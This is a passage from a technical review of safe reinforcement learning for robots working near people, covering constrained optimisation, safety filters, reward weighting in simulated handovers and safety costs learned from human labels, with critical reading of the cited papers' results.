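| 1 to 3 | 0, 0.40, 0.80 | Fast | 5% | +0.40 each |
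| 4 to 7 | 1.20 down to 1.05 | Slow | 0.5% | −0.05 each |
| 8 | 1.00 | Fast | 5% | +0.40 |
| 9 to 16 | 1.40 down to 1.05 | Slow | 0.5% | −0.05 each |
| 17 | 1.00 | Fast | 5% | +0.40 |

From round 8 onwards, the robot repeats a cycle of one fast round followed by eight slow ones, so it takes the fast route about 11% of the time and violations average exactly 1%. This matches the solution of the constrained problem, which is to take the fast route in a random 11% of episodes, with a multiplier of about 1.01. This mixture has a discounted success of 0.819, compared with 0.814 for the slow route, the only single route that meets the limit. The optimum therefore uses the whole allowance, with twice the slow route's violations, to increase discounted success by 0.005.

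No single round produces this mixture. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy usually gets the slow route, but one time in nine gets a policy with five times the permitted violations. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the loop meets its limits on average over the long run, but show that it may never settle on a single policy that meets them. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. No weighting of the three rewards singles out a policy that does this. They propose giving the policy the multiplier as an input and continuing to update the multiplier while the robot works. A robot near people would then, oddly, switch to riskier behaviour after a long spell without violations, because the multiplier falls during that spell.

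The policy can also lag behind the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues adjusted both by small steps, it took about 382,000 rollouts for the multiplier to pass the point at which the policy should have changed. The policy did not change until about 390,000, and the shortfall grew in the meantime. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treat this as a control problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The basic update adds up past excesses, which makes the cost swing above and below the limit. To reduce the overshoot, they add one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing.

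*Constrained Policy Optimization*, the other classic method, computes the multiplier afresh at every update. Each update picks, from policies close to the current one, the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit. If none qualifies, the update only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an ideal update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

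where δ caps the change in the policy and ε is the largest shift in expected cost, in any state, from choosing actions by the new policy. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the extra term is 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is loose.

The method did much better in simulation than the bound suggests. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a safety cost of 1 in any state outside a marked zone. The zone had no walls, so the robot could leave it without hitting anything. A fixed penalty of 1 produced policies with very large safety costs, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn reward. The range of workable weights was narrow here, unlike in the two-route example. Constrained Policy Optimization kept the safety cost close to the limit, but with the multiplier update the cost spiked during training.

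### What an average leaves out

A limit on expected cost does not specify how the cost is spread over episodes. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier update to PPO, a common training algorithm. They set the limit at an average collision cost of 25 per episode. In the hardest traffic, 31.6% of 500 test episodes had a cost above 100. Those episodes alone put the average above 31, so the trained policies failed to meet even the average limit.

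Tetteh and Fleming then added a reward bonus from a network that scores how well an image matches a description. The share of episodes with very high cost fell to 19.4% in the hardest traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. Part of the improvement in the hardest traffic may have come from cars doing less, since 28.6% of episodes there had no cost but earned little reward with the bonus, compared with 5.2% without it.

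Designers can limit quantities other than the average cost. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes between limits on the expected total cost, limits on the probability that the total passes a threshold, and limits that apply at every time step. *TRC* (2023) limits the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost over the worst episodes, with the designer choosing what fraction of all episodes to include. Suppose one policy exceeds a force limit by 5 newtons in 10 of every 1,000 episodes, and another exceeds it by 50 newtons in 1 of every 1,000. The average excess is 0.05 newtons per episode for both. Over the worst thousandth of episodes, the average excess is 5 newtons for the first policy and 50 for the second.

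A tail limit has this advantage only if the cost records how severe each violation is. If the cost only marks whether an episode had a violation, the average over the worst 5% of episodes is the violation rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. A stricter limit on the average cost would then have the same effect. Tail limits also need more data, because the worst thousandth of 1,000 episodes is a single episode.

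Other methods keep a running total of the cost in each episode and add it to the policy's input, so that the robot can become more careful as it nears the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses this total to handle limits on the average cost, on the probability of exceeding a threshold and on the conditional value at risk, and applies a penalty once the cost exceeds the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier and stricter version that sets the reward to minus infinity once the limit is exceeded, so that only policies certain to stay within it have a finite score. In the two-route example, with a limit of zero, both routes would score minus infinity and the robot would have to stand still.

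*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that apply the limit to every state the robot enters. It describes such limits as essential for robot manipulation and among the hardest to enforce. Some of the methods keep the robot safe during training, while others do so only after training has converged. This difference matters a great deal if the training happens on a real arm.

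### Constrained training of vision-language-action models

Researchers now apply the same techniques to vision-language-action models. SafeVLA (2025) trains such a model to maximise task return while keeping each of several safety costs below its own limit, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Two methods from 2026 use SafeVLA as their main baseline.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy inside a video model that predicts what the robot's camera would see after each action, so the real robot doesn't have to collide with anything for the policy to learn. A small network estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The safety cost of a simulated attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and a multiplier update enforces a limit of 0.2 on that cost.

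The team tested the policies in simulation on a robot arm surrounded by obstacles. With obstacles close to the target, the policy completed 64.5% of attempts, and 53.3% without a collision, compared with 45.0% without a collision for SafeVLA's method. When the obstacles were farther away but in the arm's path, the two methods performed about equally, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On a real arm, over five tasks and a modest number of trials, the policy completed 76% of attempts, and 70% without a collision. The labels record only whether the robot touched an obstacle, not the force of the contact or the distance to the obstacle, and the tests involved obstacles rather than people.

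The limit applied only to the predicted cost. At the checkpoint the team selected, the predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but about one in six successful attempts in the setting with close obstacles included a collision. *SafeDojo* cautions that the predicted cost does not show that the original limit holds in deployment.

The team still had to tune the multiplier's starting value by hand. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and an excess cost of 0.1 changed the multiplier by 0.005 per update, so the starting value worked much like a fixed penalty weight.

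Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the average with a judgement about each state. They define a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative during a violation, and train a network to estimate

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \ell(s_t)$$

This value is the lowest discounted margin from state $s$ onwards under the policy that keeps that minimum as high as possible. A negative value means that every policy eventually breaks the rule. During training, states that the network classifies as recoverable contribute only to the task reward, and the others contribute only to regaining safety. Another model produces the margins by rating camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

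In a simulated task where a robot arm reached past a single upright cylinder, 45% of attempts with Tayal and Nambi's method reached the goal without a violation, compared with 34% with SafeVLA's. The average safety cost was 3.5 instead of 13.4. To test the division between states, Tayal and Nambi used the same network on a simulated wheeled robot but subtracted its estimate as an ordinary penalty. With the penalty, safe success fell from 54% to 33%, while the safety cost rose only from 6.9 to 7.8, so the division mainly helped the robot finish its task. They have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. The method needs plenty of experience near the boundary of safety, which they say is hard to ensure where unsafe events are very rare.

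### Correcting one action at a time

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training with constraints usually makes safety a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is moving. A safety filter provides that mechanism. Engineers often build the filter from a *control barrier function*, which *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) explains as follows:

The designer writes a function $h(q)$ of the robot's position $q$ that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe. The positions with $h(q) \ge 0$ form the *safe set*. For a gripper near a hand, $h$ could be the distance between them minus a 10-centimetre margin. The filter then requires every velocity $v$ to satisfy

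$$\nabla h(q)^\top v \ge -\alpha h(q)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and α is now a constant that sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. The robot can approach fast when it is far from the boundary, but it cannot approach at all once it is at the boundary, where $h$ is zero.

If the policy's proposed velocity meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that does. Writing $a$ for $\nabla h(q)$ and $b$ for $-\alpha h(q)$, the correction is

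$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{policy}} + \frac{b - a^\top v_{\text{policy}}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a$$

When a gripper is 30 centimetres from a hand, $h$ is 0.2 metres. If α is 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second. If the policy proposes moving at 1 metre per second towards the hand and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. When $h$ is 0.05 metres, the maximum approach speed is 0.1 metres per second.

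A policy trained without a safety filter may perform worse when one is added. *SafeDojo* added the filter from *VLSA* to a policy trained by imitation. Overall success fell from 52.1% to 32.4%, and success without a collision fell from 39.0% to 28.5%. Of the attempts that succeeded, 12% included a collision, compared with 25% without the filter. The filter's corrections apparently prevented some collisions but also pushed the robot into situations from which it could not finish the task.

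### Training with the filter switched on

Yang and colleagues address this by filtering the policy's actions during training. In simulation, the robot carries out the corrected velocity, and an extra reward term penalises the original proposal:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(a^\top v_{\text{policy}} - b,\; 0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

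The reward term is zero when the proposal needs no correction. It is about −1.36 for the gripper above, using the σ of 0.5 from Yang and colleagues' navigation task. In that task, they multiplied the term by 100, while a collision subtracted only 1 point. The filter prevents collisions during training, and the reward term trains the policy to make proposals that need no correction.

In the simple navigation task, a disc crossed a flat simulated world to reach a goal. Safety meant not touching an obstacle or a wall. Yang and colleagues tested each combination of filter and reward term in over 1,000 random layouts.

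| Trained with | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy with no safety training, presumably because it had never experienced the results of its own bad proposals. The reward term accounts for nearly all the success with the filter off. Adding the filter during training raised that success rate by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues trained the policies with random disturbances to the motion, at 91.7% with both the filter and the reward term against 87.6% with the reward term alone. Filtering also prevented the disc from colliding during training, which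 the reward term alone did not do.

Yang and colleagues argue that a policy trained with both can run without a filter, which suits a humanoid robot with limited computing power and noisy sensors. But switching off the filter raised the failure rate in the basic test from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a good reason to keep it on when a robot works next to people.

Yang and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and changed course when a command would have sent it into one. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the method. The safety measures were the robot's distance from a cylinder representing each obstacle and whether its foot struck the next step. They give no failure rate for the hardware,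 and the tests did not measure contact with a person.

### What each method guarantees

The methods offer different kinds of assurance, each of which depends on its own assumptions.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average limit with multiplier update | Average cost within the limit over a long run | Training keeps up with the multiplier, and the work resembles the training |
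| Constrained Policy Optimization | Average cost near the limit after each update | Accurate estimates of cost for policies not yet tried |
| Limit on the worst episodes | A bound on average cost in a chosen fraction of episodes | Enough bad episodes to estimate that cost |
| Learned judgement of each state | None, because the estimate has errors | Experience close to the boundary of safety |
| Filter on during work | The robot stays in the safe set | Correct positions, a correct model of motion and a robot able to make the correction |
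| Filter in training only | None beyond the measured success rate | The work resembles the training |

The filter gives the strongest guarantee, but that guarantee depends on the most demanding assumptions. If a camera places the hand 5 centimetres further away than it is, a 10-centimetre margin becomes 5. A hand hidden behind a box does not enter the calculation. Constrained training has a similar weakness, because an unrecorded contact adds nothing to the safety cost and the multiplier falls as if the episode had been safe.

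The arm must also be able to slow down in time. At 1 metre per second, an arm that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, so with 20 centimetres to spare it cannot stop in time, even though $h$ is positive. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* handles such limits by counting a state as safe only if a backup policy can keep the robot safe from there. This tends to rule out states from which the robot could recover, so the paper trains an additional backup policy to allow some of them to be counted as safe.

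The simple condition above assumes the hand is still. If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.5 metres per second while the filter lets the gripper approach at 0.4, the gap closes at 0.9. To keep the gap closing at the intended 0.4, the gripper would have to back away at 0.1 metres per second, and the filter can require that only if it has a good estimate of the hand's velocity.

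## Simulated experiments that change the safety weight

Many designers still give safety a fixed weight in the reward, and they usually find that weight by trial and error. Simulation suits this work because they can train the same robot several times with different weights, including zero, and count blows to a simulated hand that no one would allow on a real one.

Designers choose quite different weights. The mobile robot in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an object. Knox and colleagues' test shows how much risk these weights allow. If a collision ends the trip and staying put earns nothing, the robot gains points on average from any trip with a better than one-in-three chance of success, even if every failure means hitting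 someone.

The robot guide dog in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) loses 4 points when it or its handler hits a wall, but 3 when either hits a pedestrian. Its designers set the weights based on success rate in simulation. They defined success as keeping up forward speed with few collisions. These weights reflect what helped training, and may not match how bad each collision would be.

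### Five weightings of one handover

Mulkana and colleagues, whose robot arm picks small objects off a person's palm, tested five weightings of the same four terms:

$$R = w_r r_r + w_s r_s + w_j r_j + w_p r_p$$

The reach term $r_r$ is the 500-point bonus or, before the gripper reaches the object, minus the distance between the gripper position $p_r$ and the hand position $p_h$. The safety term $r_s$ is $50 - F$ for a contact of $F$ newtons and 0 without contact. The other two terms concern the robot's steps, where $\delta_t$ is the size of step $t$ and $\Delta p_r$ is the gripper's movement during it:

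$$r_j = |\delta_t - \delta_{t-1}|, \qquad r_p = \frac{\lVert p_r - p_h \rVert}{\lVert p_h \rVert}\,\lVert \Delta p_r \rVert$$

Mulkana and colleagues describe $r_j$ as a penalty for jerky motion, but the printed formula adds it with a positive weight, which would reward jerkiness. A minus sign is probably missing. The proximity term $r_p$ rewards long steps while the gripper is far from the hand, and falls to zero as the gripper reaches it.

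A violation is any contact above 50 newtons, the assumed threshold of discomfort. One of the works cited for this limit, *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human-Robot Collisions* (2023), concerns collisions in which the body part cannot move away, whereas a palm held out in the air can.

| Version | Reach | Safety | Jerk | Proximity | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% of runs above 50 N |
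| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% of runs above 50 N |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Overly cautious motion |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Steadier speed, but an abrupt approach |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% of runs above 50 N |

The first unit of safety weight cut violations from 52% to 13% without worsening any measured outcome. Completion time did not change, so the first policy's hard contacts had not made it faster.

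The reward formula explains part of this. With a safety weight of zero, the robot earns 500 points however hard it makes contact. With a weight of 1, it earns 540 points for a touch of 10 newtons and 450 for a blow of 100. If contact ends the episode, discounting reduces that total by 1% for each step of delay, or about 5.4 points for the gentle touch. Slowing down for one more step therefore increases the reward only if it softens the touch by more than 5.4 newtons. With a weight of 2, the threshold falls to 2.9 newtons, so it is worthwhile for the robot to slow down more.

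At all of these weights, touching the hand can still score higher than refusing to touch it. At a weight of 2, a contact earns points overall unless the force exceeds 300 newtons. The safety term makes gentle successes score higher than rough ones, but the bonus makes nearly any success score higher than doing nothing.

Mulkana and colleagues attribute version 3's caution to too much safety weight. Yet version 5, which they chose, has the same weight of 2 and was the fastest of those that worked safely, with a median peak force below 10 newtons. They credit the added terms, which are surprisingly small for so large an effect. If the steps are in metres, like the distances, each term is worth a few hundredths of a point per step, while one newton of force is worth 2 points. Chance may have played a part, since there were only five training runs, which differed in their random numbers. The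 fall from 13% to 0.2% also followed three changes, a doubled safety weight and two new terms, so it does not measure the effect of the safety weight alone.

### The comparison with constrained methods

Mulkana and colleagues then compared version 5 with Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method. They ran each method for 1,000 simulated episodes with the hand in random positions.

| Method | Success | Average time | Mean force | Violation rate |
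|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 of the reward | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.90 N | 0.20% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.09 N | 2.41% |
| Lagrangian method | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.77 N | 0.20% |

The fixed weights matched the Lagrangian method on violations and beat it on success and time. Constrained Policy Optimization had the lowest mean force but the highest violation rate, because its forces varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44 newtons. Evidently, a few of its contacts were violent and many were light. Measuring violations per attempt also makes a policy that often fails look safer than measuring them per success. For every 100 successes, Constrained Policy Optimization had about 7 violations, the Lagrangian method 0.36 and the fixed weights 0.23.

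The last two figures are too close to tell the methods apart. Mulkana and colleagues count one violation for each, which would be 0.1% of 1,000 episodes, but they report 0.2%. They count seven violations for Constrained Policy Optimization, which would be 0.7%, but they report 2.41%. The correct denominator is unclear, but one violation in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.56%.

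The baselines probably did not have an equal chance. Mulkana and colleagues chose their own reward by comparing several weightings, but they describe no similar search for the other two methods. They also do not give the cost limit or the step size for the multiplier, both of which can determine whether such a method works at all. They did give all the methods the same observations. The Lagrangian baseline is the closer comparison because it and their method both train with soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience. Constrained Policy Optimization learns only from fresh experience and usually needs much more of it.

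The methods also have different goals. Under the Lagrangian method's 50-newton limit, contact at 10 newtons counts the same as contact at 40, whereas the weighted reward rises with every newton avoided. This may be why the Lagrangian method pressed harder on average while breaking the limit no more often. A fairer test would give the Lagrangian method a lower force limit, or a cost that rises with force.

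In *Human-Robot Gym*, Thumm, Trost and Althoff wrote that no one had yet fairly compared reinforcement learning methods for human-robot collaboration under guaranteed safety. They built a shared set of simulated tasks, with a safety filter, to make such comparisons possible. Mulkana and colleagues used their own simulator and task, so their results cannot be compared with those of other groups.

### From the simulator to twelve people

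In simulation, random variation in the arm's actions produced late spikes in speed that the trained policy alone did not prevent. Mulkana and colleagues therefore added a filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 \le 0.30 \text{ joules}$$

With $m$ set at 0.93 kilograms, the highest permitted speed is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.30 / 0.93}$, or about 0.80 metres per second. When the policy commands a faster movement, the filter reduces the speed to that limit and keeps the direction. A separate, earlier step smooths out rapid jitter.

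They write that the filter guarantees a contact force below 50 newtons. It guarantees the energy limit, but the force also depends on what the gripper hits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* models a collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the compressed tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy lost from motion is stored in the spring. Setting the two equal gives the peak force

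$$F = v\sqrt{k\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $k$ the stiffness of the tissue, and $m_R$ and $m_H$ the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For the 0.93-kilogram gripper at full speed and a free hand of 0.5 kilograms, the mass used in the simulator, the force stays below 50 newtons only if $k$ is under about 12,000 newtons per metre. That corresponds to 12 newtons for each millimetre of compression. If the hand rests on a bench and cannot move away, the same speed and stiffness give about 85 newtons.

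The 0.93 kilograms is also an assumption. According to the review, a robot's effective mass depends on its pose and on the direction of contact. Its worked example uses 3 kilograms, which at 0.80 metres per second carries 0.97 joules, more than three times the filter's budget. The model also covers only the first impact. An arm can keep pressing after it has nearly stopped, when its kinetic energy is too low for the filter to intervene.

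None of this caused problems in the physical trials. Twelve people each held five objects in two hand positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 newtons in all of them, below 7 in 95%, and below 3 in most. Typical forces differed clearly by object shape and were highest for the cylinder and the screw and lowest for the cube. The closer hand position also produced higher forces. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests behind these comparisons fit eight participants rather than twelve, and Mulkana and colleagues do not explain why.

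These trials provide little evidence about the safety weight, because Mulkana and colleagues tested only the chosen policy on the real arm, always with the filter on. The low forces could have come from the reward, the filter or the participants' behavior. The team told participants to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup.

The robot may have needed the participants to adjust their hands. In 30 separate tests of reaching for random points, half the attempts missed by more than a centimetre, and the average vertical error was 4.2 centimetres. Mulkana and colleagues attribute this partly to differences between the simulated and the real arm, and partly to the filter, which they think suppresses corrections near the target. They state that the participants' adjustments did not affect the force measurements. That is hard to accept without evidence, since a person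 who gently raises a palm to a gripper that has stopped short will produce a low force reading. They report forces for the 360 handovers, but no success rate or completion time.

### A penalty that stopped the robot from working

In the palm task, the robot kept making contact because the bonus was large. A heavier penalty can stop a robot from making contact. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) found this in *Trajectory First* with a simulated robot arm that had to press a button.

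Braun and colleagues study variety rather than safety. They train a set of policies that solve one task in different ways, so that if one stops working, another may still succeed. An established method for this, Domino, rewards the policies for differing from one another while keeping each one's task reward near the best found so far. When Braun and colleagues raised the penalty for collisions, Domino produced policies that never touched the button. These policies failed the task completely, but they would look safe if judged only by collisions.

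Braun and colleagues' own method still pressed the button. The version of their paper published in 2026 describes two training stages. The first searches over whole movements, each a smooth curve, and keeps several that earn a high reward. The second trains ordinary step-by-step policies to reproduce them. These policies therefore begin with a working way to press the button, whereas a policy that starts from random actions may incur the collision penalty many times before it first succeeds.

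The contrast suggests that the penalty had made success too hard to discover, rather than making inaction the best available behaviour. In that case, the remedy is a better starting policy, and lowering the penalty would give up safety unnecessarily. The experiment does not show how high the penalty must be before this problem appears, because Braun and colleagues do not state how far they raised it.

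### A wider margin or a heavier penalty

Hao varied both the weight of the safety term and its form, using the simulated arm that reaches past two pillars. The per-step reward in full is

$$r = -d + 5g + p - 0.03\sigma - 1.5\,\Phi - 2H - 0.2\,c - 0.05$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the goal, $g$ is 1 on arrival, $p$ is any progress made since the last step, $\sigma$ is the squared change in step size, $H$ penalises rising above the pillars, and $c$ is 1 inside a pillar. The term under study is $\Phi$, which for each pillar is

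$$\Phi = \left(\frac{80 - x}{80}\right)^2$$

when the gripper is $x$ millimetres from the surface and $x$ is under 80. It is zero farther out and 1 inside the pillar.

Engineers call $\Phi$ an artificial potential field, but the reward term does not have the form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the best policy unchanged. Hao states that this guarantee does not apply.

Hao trained each arm with 30-millimetre-radius pillars and tested it with pillars up to 55 millimetres in radius. The arm did not observe the pillars, so it followed the same path whatever their size. An attempt counted as a safe success if the gripper reached the goal without entering a pillar.

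| Weight on $\Phi$ | Collision penalty | Training runs | Clearance | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 10 | 25.0 mm | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 67.8 mm | 55.6% | 54.4% |

Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 did not increase the margin between the gripper and the pillars, and multiplying it by 50 increased the margin in only some training runs. A 10-point penalty for a single step inside a pillar is twice the success bonus, but even a penalty that large does not reward the arm for widening the gap once the gripper avoids contact.

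The default proximity term made no statistically significant difference to safe success when the pillars were the same size as in training. It helped only when they were larger. A designer who tested only under training conditions would have concluded that the extra margin was useless and that the longer path it caused wasted time.

Hao also gave the arm data on the pillars' positions and sizes. Without the proximity term, it still collided in 13.5% of attempts with pillars of the training size and 83.1% with the largest. Hao tentatively suggests that the reward never made a detour worthwhile. If that is right, better sensors would not help the robot avoid these collisions.

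Doubling the default proximity weight brought back the problem of inaction in a milder form. Collisions with the largest pillars fell from 5.8% in the matching ten default runs to 1.4%, and the path grew by about a third. Although this weight ranked first on collisions, three of its ten runs hardly ever reached the goal, and the other seven averaged under 80% safe success at the training size.

The heavier collision penalties did not stop the arm from reaching the goal, unlike in the button task. Hao's reward subtracts the remaining distance at every step, so the arm loses reward by waiting, and collisions do not end the episode. Hao did not report whether the proximity term would have prevented the rise to 100% collisions in the preliminary runs, where collisions did end the episode.

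Because the arm could pass through pillars, a policy that collided in 80% of its attempts still reached the goal almost every time, so the success rate did not show how safe the policy was. Hao therefore treats the collision rates as a measure of behaviour under this reward, not of physical safety.

*Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) also uses a distance penalty. Once the gripper is inside a margin, the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the distance, so it is about five times larger at 1 centimetre than at 5. According to the paper, this encourages collision-free motion but does not formally guarantee it.

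### What a simulated hand leaves out

Hao's arm trained beside intangible pillars that drifted by up to 15 millimetres either way. Mulkana and colleagues' arm trained beside a flat plate with roughly the mass of a hand and some friction, but no fingers to trap and no reflexes. Experiments like these can show that one reward leads to gentler contact or a wider margin than another under identical conditions, with enough training runs to rule out chance. They can also reveal, before anyone stands next to the robot, that a reward favours collisions or inaction.

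Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of the violation rate, but only for the simulated hand. About 300,000 episodes without a violation would put that rate below 0.001% with 95% confidence. If the simulated contact were softer than a real one, the rate for a real hand could still be much higher. In the collision model above, the force grows with the square root of the stiffness, so a palm four times as stiff as the simulated plate would receive twice the force at the same speed. The points in the reward would then correspond to different forces on a real hand, and a safety weight tuned in the simulator would no longer limit those forces to the same degree.

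A simulator also cannot establish how much force is too much. According to the review, the standard's limits come from tests that measured how much pressure caused pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Those tests applied slow, sustained pressure, and the standard scales the results up for short impacts. A designer has to take a limit like this from outside the simulation, which will then apply it to everyone as if it were exact.

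In the physical handovers, the forces differed noticeably between participants, which Mulkana and colleagues attributed to hand position and individual comfort. Some participants moved their hands to help the gripper finish, which the simulated plate never did.

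## Human safety labels and how well they capture danger

The constrained methods described earlier need a safety cost at every time step. A simulator can calculate one because it has the exact position of every object and the force of every contact. Near real people, some dangers are hard to write as a formula, such as a gripper swinging a sharp part past someone's face without touching it. A person watching can recognise the danger and label it. But people usually judge a stretch of behaviour as a whole, while training needs costs for particular moments within it.

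### From a labelled run to a cost at each step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a method that later studies use as a baseline. RLSF assumes that the designer has a reward for the task and a limit on the total safety cost, but no function for calculating that cost.

Between rounds of training, a rater watches a complete run. The software divides the run into segments, and the rater marks a segment unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. Every step then inherits the label of its segment. A network trained on these labels estimates the probability that a given state and action are safe. The best possible estimate is

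$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

where $d_g$ is how often that state and action occur in segments marked safe, and $d_b$ how often they occur in segments marked unsafe. The safety cost is 1 wherever the estimate falls below one half, and 0 elsewhere. The policy then trains on this cost with the multiplier update.

Labels inherited from a whole run are noisy. Suppose a rater labels 100 runs of a handover and marks 60 of them unsafe. The arm's starting pose is harmless but appears in every run, so its estimated probability of being safe is 0.4 and it receives a cost of 1. If the rater had marked only 40 runs unsafe, the estimate would be 0.6 and the cost 0. A hard blow to the hand occurs only in unsafe runs, so its estimate is 0 in both cases. Labeling shorter segments reduces the noise but requires more labels.

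With a perfect rater, these errors can only make the robot too cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost, as long as the labelled data include every state. But human raters can miss danger. If they mark more than half of the segments containing a dangerous moment as safe, the estimate rises above one half and the learned cost of that moment is zero.

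RLSF shows the rater only novel runs, to save time. The software sorts similar states into the same bin and counts a run as novel if it visits enough bins that no earlier labelled run visited. Novel runs become rarer as the policy settles, so the rater gets fewer queries over time. Choosing runs by novelty worked better than choosing them at random or by the network's uncertainty, with about 1,950 queries against a budget of 2,000. However, novelty depends on what the sensors record. If a sleeve catches on the gripper during an otherwise familiar motion and the recorded state doesn't reflect it, the rater may never see that run.

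The table gives four of the 11 benchmark tasks, all simulated.

| Task | What counted as a violation | Runs labelled | Return, learned cost (known cost) | Violations, learned cost (known cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Leaving a marked strip | 890 | 36.4 (45.3) | 1.9% of steps (0.4%) |
| Walker2d | Exceeding a speed | 4,170 | 2,783 (2,947) | 0.05% of steps (0.16%) |
| Point Goal | Hitting an obstacle | 7,892 | 24.7 (26.2) | 35.1 per run (34.2), limit 40 |
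| Car Push | Hitting an obstacle | 3,368 | 1.5 (3.1) | 27.7 per run (20.5), limit 35 |

The learned-cost figures are averages over six training runs, while the known-cost figures come from the best run, which puts RLSF at a disadvantage. RLSF still came within about 80% of the known-cost performance in seven of the 11 tasks.

In the tasks with obstacles, each step needed its own label because contacts were too brief to locate within a longer segment. At 1,000 steps per run, Point Goal needed about 7.9 million labels, which would take roughly 2,200 hours at one per second. A script with access to the true cost supplied them all. Tasks with whole-run labels needed only 647 to 4,170 each, but they concerned speed limits and forbidden areas rather than contact.

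One result suggests that labels could be reused on a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from a simple point-shaped robot and used it to train a four-legged one on the same obstacle task. The four-legged robot had an average cost of 37, compared with 41 when it trained on the true cost, and earned slightly less reward. For this to work, they left the robot's own motion out of the learned cost. Leaving it out would be a mistake near people, because the same contact at the same place is more dangerous from a heavier or faster arm.

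### Finding the moment of violation

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) replace the inherited labels and do not assume that the designer knows the limit. Their network processes a run in order and estimates, at each step $t$, a factor $P_t$ that multiplies the probability that no violation has occurred so far. The product of these factors is the probability that the whole run is acceptable, and the safety cost of a step is $-\ln P_t$.

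A run of three steps with factors of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.98 has a 49% chance of being acceptable. The steps' costs are 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, so the middle step accounts for nearly all of the total. Under RLSF, a rater who rejected the run would give all three steps the same label. The new method learns to tell them apart because steps like the first and last also appear in runs that raters accept.

The designer chooses what share of runs must be acceptable, and training limits the expected total cost to the negative logarithm of that share. Low and colleagues used 90%, which gives a limit of about 0.105. A robot working near people would need a much higher share, so a policy that met it would produce few violations to label.

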